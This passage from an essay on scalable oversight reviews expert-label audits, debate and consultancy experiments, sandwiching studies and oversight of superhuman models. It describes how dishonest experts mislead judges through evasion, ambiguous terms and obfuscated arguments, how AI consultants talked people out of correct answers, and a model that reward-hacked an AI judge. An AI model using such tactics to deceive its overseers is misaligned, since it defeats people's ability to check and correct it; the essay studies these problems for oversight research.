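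A bad explanation can also sound better than a good one. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger model decides which parts to accept. It asked what fraction of the draft would be accepted, on average, if the same model did both jobs. The official solution said less than 1, because different routines on a computer chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the theory doesn't involve chips. A layperson would probably have thought the remark about chips showed deeper knowledge, and an engineer might defend it because real hardware does behave that way.

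This check works for a superhuman model only if someone can follow the explanation and the explanation contains the considerations that matter. A formal mathematical proof comes closest to meeting both conditions, because a computer can check every step and people only need to confirm that it proves the right theorem. An explanation of why one treatment is better than another is much closer to the chip example.

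### Pay that depends on other experts' verdicts

If there are no gold labels, a developer can pay an expert a bonus whenever their label matches that of another expert who worked separately. If the experts can't talk to each other and expect each other to be honest, doing the work properly may be the easiest way to match. This assumes that careful work leads different people to the same answer and that there isn't an easier way to match. Labelers could, for example, all think of marking every image as healthy, so some schemes pay more for agreeing on an uncommon answer.

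The scheme also pays experts less for being right when their colleagues are wrong. If the expert who rejects the mistaken doctrine answers honestly, they match each colleague 81 percent of the time. If they pretended to believe the doctrine, they would match each colleague 91 percent of the time and earn about an eighth more in bonuses.

Some evidence suggests that labelers respond to this kind of pressure. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling in *The Consensus Trap* and found that workers on online platforms often hide their own opinions because requesters may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions. They argue that researchers too often treat disagreement as noise when it may reflect real differences in experience. Many of their examples concern poorly paid workers and questions such as what counts as aggressive language. A cardiologist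 on a good hourly rate is presumably freer to disagree, and "which assessment is more accurate?" has a right answer more often than "is this offensive?" does. But a majority vote can just as easily overrule a cardiologist who is right.

The equivalent for AI would be to reward copies of a model for agreeing. Copies can already agree without doing any work, so the reward would make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

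### How often expert labels are wrong

The results of several audits of Humanity's Last Exam depend heavily on what counts as an error. Its makers estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4 percent of the questions. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18 percent, but it would have been 25 percent if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the AI research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare biology and chemistry answers with published research, and found about 29 percent of the answers wrong or misleading.

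The exam's makers respond that some questions draw on specialists' own laboratory experience, which outsiders often can't confirm from the literature. This is plausible and a reason to distrust the highest estimate. But it also means that an outside auditor still can't tell this kind of knowledge from a mistake.

The way the makers selected questions probably raised the error rate. They accepted a question for review only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that test easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Specialists made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt was a different question, that 4 percent had a wrong official answer, and that the models were marked wrong on all of those. These 2,800 questions would make up 22 percent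 of the ones that passed. The same thing will happen whenever developers look for questions on which experts still beat AI, and it will get worse as the models improve and fail fewer of the questions with correct official answers.

Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions and left 668 unchanged. They revised 1,143, in some cases changing only the written solution and not the answer. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair, and Alibaba's own specialists made the final decision. Even with this process, they could not determine whether the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the total, were sound. Each of these has a note on what kind of specialist could settle it. Part of the reason so many are unresolved is that the teams attempted repairs only in fields where they could establish the right answer fairly reliably.

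The exam's makers have also kept correcting it. A September 2026 update on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes HLE-Rolling, a version they have spent a year cleaning up with internal checks and outside feedback. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score may have little to do with the corrections.

### Models that check the experts

Some of the evidence against expert labels now comes from the models those labels are supposed to test. When Zhai and colleagues retested several models on questions whose wording or official answer they had corrected, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14 to 52 percent. Many of the models' apparent mistakes seem to have been errors in the exam. The comparison is somewhat circular, however, because models also helped find the faulty questions and suggest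 repairs. Experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues studied this reversal more directly in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025). They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which people had judged whether one text was consistent with another. Four language models judged the same examples, each with four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. When the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either verdict.

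By this measure, between 6 and 21 percent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The models were far from reliable auditors, since the human label was wrong in slightly under half of the disagreements. But when the models disagreed with more than 95 percent confidence, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. A researcher with a limited budget could start by sending an expert the disagreements where the models were most confident.

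The study counted labels as correct when the models agreed with the original labelers, and never rechecked them. It would therefore have missed any mistake that the models and labelers shared, so the true error rates may be higher. This is the shared doctrine problem again, and it is likely to be common because language models learn much of what they know from text that experts wrote.

Disagreements about labels were also easy to settle in these tasks. In one example, the labelers had marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a passage that called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, and anyone who reads both can see that the label was wrong. But if a model disputes a cardiologist's ranking, a researcher can't tell which is right by rereading the ranking. The researcher can ask another cardiologist, who may defer to the model. Munir and colleagues warn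 that people who check a model's labels tend to be anchored by its answer. Hiding the model's answer, as Nahum and colleagues did, removes that influence, but it also keeps the cardiologist from seeing any good reasons the model had.

The researcher could save money by accepting the model's corrections without review. When Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed suspect labels this way, the models they trained on the data improved by up to 4 percent. But the model's corrections then determine which human judgments its successor learns from. If the model is wrong about a point of cardiology, it will remove the labels of the cardiologists who were right.

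## Experiments in which people play the more knowledgeable party

A few research teams have paid specialists to defend wrong answers, to see how often someone who knows less would believe them. These experiments resemble a deliberate rehearsal for overseeing AI more closely than a labeler audit does, because the experimenters know the right answer and the expert has a reason to hide it.

### OpenAI's physics debates

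Besides describing a thought experiment about a physicist who earns more by sounding right, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with real people. At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and paid online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Debate still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on it.

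By the end of 2019, the team had settled on a stricter test. Two people who understood a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky questions, debated it in front of someone who didn't. One was honest throughout, and the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

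*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up from December 2020, reports that they later selected judges who had answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and gotten at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges were therefore careful readers who didn't know the subject, much like a researcher auditing a cardiologist.

### Evasion, framing and ambiguity

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters could avoid awkward questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what the question meant, then asked one of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive arguments.

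Dishonest debaters could also control how the judge saw the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown than when they made their own case. The team therefore had both sides present an argument at the same time and then attack each other's.

To deal with evasion, the team made each debate narrow down to a single claim, a process they called recursion. Each debater supported their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to the other's argument. The other side could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. This continued until there was nothing left to challenge or the debate reached its maximum number of rounds. The judge focused on the last, narrow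 disagreement, and whoever won that won the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. They have to put the extra one somewhere, so they say that five of the nine are up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four. The dishonest debater then says that two of the five are from 6 to 10, and the honest debater says that only one is. The judge can now settle the debate by checking the numbers from 6 to 10, without counting all the primes up to 20.

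But "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, but the dishonest debater has already counted 5 among the smaller numbers. If it doesn't, the range contains only one. The dishonest debater can wait to see which part of the argument is attacked, then choose the meaning that protects it.

The same thing happened in the physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the ice, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does displace more water than before. If the honest debater instead denied that the water would spill over, the dishonest debater could switch to the ice and the air together. Honest debaters often failed to convince the judge when they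 explained this trick in a few hundred characters.

The team responded with cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

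With people, the team approximated this by replaying the debate from the disputed claim whenever an answer surprised the questioner. A losing debater could have kept going back forever, so the method relied on the good faith of the person playing the liar. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable for testing a mechanism intended for software. It wouldn't be safe with a labeler who was trying to deceive. A researcher can still borrow part of the idea by asking a cardiologist to define the terms in a written justification before the researcher reveals which step looks doubtful.

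### Flaws that neither expert can find

Even with these rules, an honest debater had to know where the opponent's mistake was. In one debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that water from one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say why.

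Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest expert could create this situation on purpose, and called the result an obfuscated argument. The expert starts with a false answer and looks for a related claim that has about an even chance of being true. The expert then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these two steps must be wrong, but it isn't obvious which. The expert supports each step in the same way until the argument is very long.

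In a formal-logic version of this, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one claim is false after each round. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding the false one. The dishonest expert doesn't know which claim is false either, and an equally able opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

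A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, and honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest case for two examples from the physics problems, and already had more than 20 questions in one and about 30 in the other. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a small point for the honest side to win. A judge who decides whether to trust arguments by their length will therefore accept some false ones or reject some true ones.

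Barnes and Christiano could, as far as they could tell, construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They agreed with a commenter's summary that an expert can generally build an argument whose flaw an equally competent expert can't find. But this evidence comes from a small group working on a small set of problems. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found some of the flaws.

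Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The physics team avoided questions of this kind. It dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain why. The problem may be worse in medicine, where a cardiologist's view of a borderline case may depend on having seen many similar patients. If a researcher hires a second cardiologist to criticize the first, the critic may know that a verdict is wrong and still be unable to show the researcher why.

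### Arguments that can survive some doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each of these a probability. The estimator doesn't have to point to a particular flaw, so one who knows that something is wrong somewhere can spread their doubts over the whole argument.

The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if they can break the problem into solvable parts and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. Many long arguments aren't stable. If a conclusion depends on 1,024 independent steps and each is 99.99 percent likely to be right, there is a 90 percent chance that all of them are. Few people could tell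 99.99 percent confidence from 99.9 percent, but if each step is only 99.9 percent likely to be right, the chance falls to 36 percent.

Software testing can be less sensitive to individual errors. A programmer might run so many tests that together they make it likely that the code works, even if nobody fully trusts any one of them. However, according to the paper, there may be problems that cannot be broken down in a way that is both efficient and stable.

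Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on the same assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Writing at the UK AI Security Institute, they outline how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for research inside the company. The method gives no answer when an argument isn't stable. That is safer than a wrong answer, but the method won't be much use if unanswered cases are common. They don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way.

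In an early test, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The stability idea still suggests that, in labeler audits, several separate reasons for a verdict are safer than one long chain of reasoning in which every link has to hold.

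### Debates about short stories

The OpenAI team gave up statistical comparisons because they were slow, so its reports are better evidence of how debate fails than of how often it fails. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured the failure rate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument.

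The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

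Judges' scores depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

The scoring heavily penalized judges who were confident and wrong. Before the deduction, a judge who gave the right answer a probability of 90 percent scored −0.15, one who gave it 50 percent scored −1, and one who gave it 10 percent scored −3.3.

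In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to only one expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The expert could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that the judge could read as much as in a debate.

Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Debates also averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong official answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a very good judge would have reached about 92.5 percent.

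The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy partway through the project and the group of debaters changed over time. Judges also varied a great deal in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 percent of the time. This fits the suggestion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies judges' strengths and weaknesses.

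Michael and colleagues then looked at what had gone wrong in each debate or consultancy that ended in a mistake. Some mistakes had more than one cause.

| What went wrong | Share of mistakes in consultancies | Share of mistakes in debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| The honest expert failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
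| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest expert played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The honest expert didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| The question or official answer was bad | 4% | 13% |
| The judge decided on superficial behavior | 8% | 13% |
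| The judge stopped right after changing their mind | 4% | 8% |

Each condition had only about 25 mistakes, so small differences in the table mean little. But many of the problems in debates look fixable. The organizers could require an extra round before a judge decides, and more skilled honest debaters would miss less evidence. The main problem in consultancy would probably get worse with more skilled experts, because those who lie would be better at hiding the evidence.

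### Why a more skilled expert can be harder to audit alone

Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts. GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations it had already used, and was even worse at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

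| Who plays the expert | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

Debate worked better with the more skilled experts, and consultancy worked worse. Debaters use some of their extra skill to expose the other side's mistakes, while consultants use all of it to persuade the judge, whether or not they are right. But the results for GPT-4 didn't differ significantly from those for people, so this pattern is less certain than the advantage of debate among human experts. The pattern also depends on honest debaters gaining more from their skill than dishonest ones, which Michael and colleagues say needs more testing.

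A researcher who audits a single labeler is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Better specialists will presumably make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at defending the ones they make. Asking them more questions may not help much, because they choose which evidence to mention. Michael and colleagues' results suggest that it would help to pay a second expert to look for what the first one left out.

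Labelers are right more than half the time, so a skeptical researcher may reject more good labels than bad ones. If consultants defended each side equally often, the figures above imply that judges rejected about 12 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a researcher checking 100 labels, 95 of them right, would reject about 11 good labels and 3 bad ones. A researcher who knew how reliable the labeler was would reject fewer good labels, but would probably also catch fewer bad ones.

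### Critics of critics

An opponent may not be necessary if nobody is trying to mislead. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 32 graduates worked through 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two people's answers and reasoning, then wrote a critique and their own answer. Others did the same with two of those critiques, and in two of the subjects, participants also critiqued the critiques from that stage.

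In high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for the first answers to 83 percent for the critiques, 91 percent for the critiques of critiques and 94 percent at the last stage. In English reading comprehension, it rose from 49 to 58, 61 and 67 percent. People generally didn't take longer at the later stages, and they became more confident.

Part of the improvement came from having more people work on each question. A final-stage answer in mathematics took about as much work as seven direct answers, and a majority vote among seven was right 86 percent of the time. The critiques themselves therefore added closer to 8 percentage points than 28. On one set of civil service exam questions, where the experiment stopped one stage earlier, the critiques beat a vote of five direct answers by only 2 points, or one or two questions out of 64.

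Wen and colleagues chose people of similar ability for every stage, so the later critics never oversaw anyone who knew much more than they did. No one had a reason to defend a wrong answer, either. The experiment is good evidence that a team of equals should review one another's reasoning rather than just vote, but it provides little evidence about how well a layperson could judge a cardiologist's work by reading critiques from two other cardiologists.

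### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. The judges in the short-story experiments, by contrast, had no opinion about the answer when they started. People played only the judges in the COVID-19 study, and the experts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

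Judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, up from 63.2 percent before it. After a consultancy they were right 60.0 percent of the time, down slightly from 61.4 percent. The gap between debate and consultancy was larger for judges with mainstream views, who were right 71 percent of the time after debates and 56 percent after consultancies. For skeptics the figures were 69 and 64 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

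The consultant did the most damage when it argued against a judge who had started with the right answer. In 140 such sessions, only 49 percent of judges still had the right answer at the end. A researcher who correctly doubts a label could likewise be talked out of that doubt by a confident labeler. The study offers some hope that a second expert would help, but it tested this on claims that ordinary people had opinions about, not questions that only specialists understand.

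### Missing information and missing ability

Experiments with people revealed some of these problems before AI models could. In 2023, GPT-4 was so bad at lying that consultancy looked about as good as debate. Only the human consultants showed how easily a skilled expert could mislead a judge. Two years later, GPT-4o was persuading people to abandon correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained a single model to get high scores from an AI judge. The scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. This is close to what the physicist argument predicted, although the judge was also a model.

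The experiments are less convincing as measurements of how well an overseer would do, because they created the expertise gap in different ways. An overseer may lack information, such as the text of a story, or the ability to tell what the information means. The right quotation can often settle a dispute for an overseer who lacks only information, but it may not help one who can't interpret it.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a story from the judge tests only a limited kind of expertise gap. A judge who read the story would have known as much about it as the debaters. Lying is also harder in this setup, since an honest debater can usually refute a false claim by finding the relevant passage.

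Debate has done worse when judges could see the text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers produced arguments and counterarguments for right and wrong answers, and judges had up to five minutes to decide with the passage in front of them. When the rules only mildly encouraged judges to skip questions they were unsure about, those who saw no arguments were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw both arguments and counterarguments. In the earlier *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a single round of arguments had not helped judges either, although short extracts from the passage had.

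*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues don't settle this, because their judges couldn't question the writers and their debates were shorter than most of those run by Michael and colleagues. But *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the New York University experiments and later work, reports that Google DeepMind also got no positive results on tests such as GPQA, which had no hidden text and used weaker models as judges.

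More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics in front of human judges. The debaters had no source that was hidden from the judges. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, where chance was 50 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Some questions depended on facts that a judge could have looked up, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed.

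Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in ability, but only with AI judges. The judges had to decide whether a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem was right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, and only where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting them. A second cardiologist acting as critic would easily be better than a researcher with no medical training at recognizing wrong answers, but the researcher would find it harder to check the critic's claims, unless the critic pointed to something as simple as a finding that wasn't in the imaging report.

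The physics debates are the closest match to a labeler audit among these experiments. The OpenAI team had also tried hiding texts from judges, but preferred physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to them. A researcher can often read the same patient file as the cardiologist and still not know which assessment is better. Michael and colleagues' 84 percent is therefore probably higher than a researcher could achieve by hiring a second cardiologist to argue with the first. The physics debates offer no comparable figure, but they show that the second cardiologist could be right and still lose the argument.

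## What happens to the comparison when models pass the best experts

Auditing expert labelers can be useful practice for overseeing superhuman models even if experts stop supplying useful labels once models surpass them. The objection that expert labeling is a stopgap combines that prediction with a separate claim, that the audits teach researchers nothing about what comes next. The prediction can be true without the claim being true, because a rehearsal can be useful even though it is temporary, as simulator training is for pilots.

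A labeler audit is difficult because the cardiologist knows more than the researcher, and the researcher faces the same difficulty with a model that has overtaken the cardiologist. If the model is only slightly better, a researcher with no medical training probably can't tell it apart from the cardiologist. Cotra made a similar point about sandwiching. If a method helps less knowledgeable people match more knowledgeable ones in several fields and at several levels of ability, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

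However, once models pass the best experts, no human can act as referee, and the expertise gap can keep growing. The gap between a cardiologist and a researcher is limited, but nobody knows of a similar limit for models.

### Two gaps instead of one

Cotra acknowledges that sandwiching is harder than it needs to be commercially, because it means refusing to use the best overseers available. Companies that buy expert labels instead hire someone who knows at least as much as the model. This closes the knowledge gap between the model and the expert judging it, but creates another between the expert and the researcher who has to check the labels.

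Once the model surpasses the labeler, the researcher can't fully check the cardiologist, and the cardiologist can't fully check the model. Auditing the cardiologist becomes the first step in a longer oversight process. The researcher's experience with that step is still useful, but it is much less informative about the second step, where the cardiologist knows less than the model.

### Experts who struggle to stump the models

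Some experts are already finding it harder to teach the models. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025) describes a linguistics specialist who helped train OpenAI's models. The specialist could come up with three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that stumped its successor, GPT-5. In a 40-hour week, that would mean about 27 hours of work for each task instead of 11.

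This is one person's account of one field, but the same trend would also make the remaining tasks less reliable. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a growing share of the tasks that models seem to fail would be ones where the experts had made a mistake.

Even so, demand for the work has kept growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for more customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

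Strong demand for experts doesn't show that they know more than the models, because not all of the work depends on superior knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took jobs through Mercor. In the first, she wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. In the second, she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate, and a person can notice a wrong tone without being a better writer than the chatbot.

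Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so expert labels could remain useful for some time after a model becomes better than the experts at the task. They stop being useful when the experts can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

### Where software can be the referee

Go probably reached that point years ago. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, is thought to have made moves that even top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. This didn't hinder its training, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

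Mathematics is becoming a similar case. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. If a system writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The checker doesn't need the system's mathematical ability, and it can check proofs far too long for a person to read. The obfuscated arguments that defeated the OpenAI physics team worked because a judge could check only a small part of them. A proof checker would reject such an argument at the first step that didn't follow.

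People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which can be hard. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing any number by 0 also gives 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Mathematicians may therefore be more useful for checking definitions and choosing problems than for checking proofs.

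No proof checker can compare two cardiology assessments. Developers could wait to see what happens to the patient, but that may take years, and the outcome depends partly on luck. They also never find out how the same patient would have done under the other treatment plan. Share price predictions are easier to score, because developers can later look up how every share did, including the ones the model rejected.

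Oversight is thus easiest to test in fields where people need it least. Experimenters could take advantage of this by asking laypeople to judge an AI system's informal arguments about mathematical claims that a proof checker has already settled, and revealing the checker's verdicts only at the end. The checker would replace the clinicians in Cotra's medical example, and the experiment would work even if the system were a better mathematician than anyone alive.

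This would test oversight across a gap that no human referee could cover. But the results might not apply to cardiology, where arguments rarely consist of steps that are each clearly right or wrong.

### An early success, and what may have caused it

The first sandwiching experiment seemed to show that people could get better answers from a model that knew more than they did. Bowman and colleagues gave participants a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

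| | MMLU | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants who simply talked to the assistant, without any special oversight method, closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the model's best result and the highest human estimate. Some asked for individual facts before raising the main question, or restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself.

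The experiment was small and made the participants' job easier than real oversight would be. They learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. The results for each test came from only four people. Each group started with five, but one person in each did much better than the others without the assistant, scoring 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on the stories, and both beat the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two because the design requires people who know less than the model, but acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

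The participants also became overconfident. On the MMLU questions where the confidence of their combined vote was at least 99 percent, they were right only 81 percent of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalyzed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation were also less likely to be right, even though restarting was one of the strategies that had seemed helpful.

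Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement may come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and trust the assistant on the rest. As a rough calculation, suppose people know the answers to 43 percent of the questions and guess among four options on the others. They would score 57 percent, as the participants did on their own. The assistant also scored 57 percent when the experimenters asked it each question directly. If people relied on it whenever they didn't know the answer, they would score about 75 percent (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57), which is almost exactly what the participants achieved with its help.

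The close match is partly a coincidence. The calculation assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. It probably doesn't, because people and models tend to find the same questions difficult. Longer conversations may also be a sign of harder questions rather than a cause of mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy for the questions about stories, so something else must explain the improvement there.

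But if the simple strategy produced much of the gain, it will help less as models improve. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the same people would score 97 percent. That two-point gain would disappear if they were wrong about 5 percent of the answers they thought they knew.

The same thing could happen in a labeler audit. A machine-learning researcher might catch a cardiologist's statistical mistakes because the researcher knows more about statistics. The labels would improve and the audit might look like a success, but it would provide little evidence of how the researcher would do against a model that knew more about both cardiology and statistics.

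### When the overseer has little to add

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on subjects most people know almost nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. On their own, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. After questioning GPT-3.5, they were right 71 percent of the time, but they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers. The instructions had even recommended the strategies that participants in the earlier experiment found useful.

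The participants did catch some of the model's mistakes. Each person saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 40 of those cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. But overall accuracy was 71 percent, so the participants must also have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had originally got right, and on balance their skepticism slightly lowered accuracy.

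Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were better at spotting its mistakes than the other half, and scored 73 percent overall compared with the others' 69 percent. The overall difference was too small to rule out chance, and neither group beat the model. These results are consistent with the short-story experiments, where hearing from both sides helped, and suggest that debate could reduce the damage from a wrong answer without making the overseer more accurate than the model.

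The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. That half scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for the rest.

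The suggestions were part of the problem, since specialists thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to help a non-expert. The freelancers' own research didn't protect them from the model's mistakes either. After searching the web, they became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. This was true even of a later group who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms a few true details in a wrong answer may start to trust the rest.

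Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 percent. The top two scored 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. But two others scored only 50 and 58 percent, and with scores this varied, ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps. Researchers could easily test this in a labeler audit by having half of them form their own view of two cardiology assessments before seeing the cardiologist's ranking, while the other half see the ranking first.

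These results weaken the claim that auditing experts teaches nothing about overseeing models that surpass them. Researchers can already study overseers who have almost no knowledge to contribute by assigning auditors subjects they know nothing about. Such audits can show, without a superhuman model, that checking a few facts can make someone more confident in a wrong answer. But the results also suggest that a method's success with a small expertise gap is weak evidence of how it would do with a large one.

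### Measuring oversight as the gap widens

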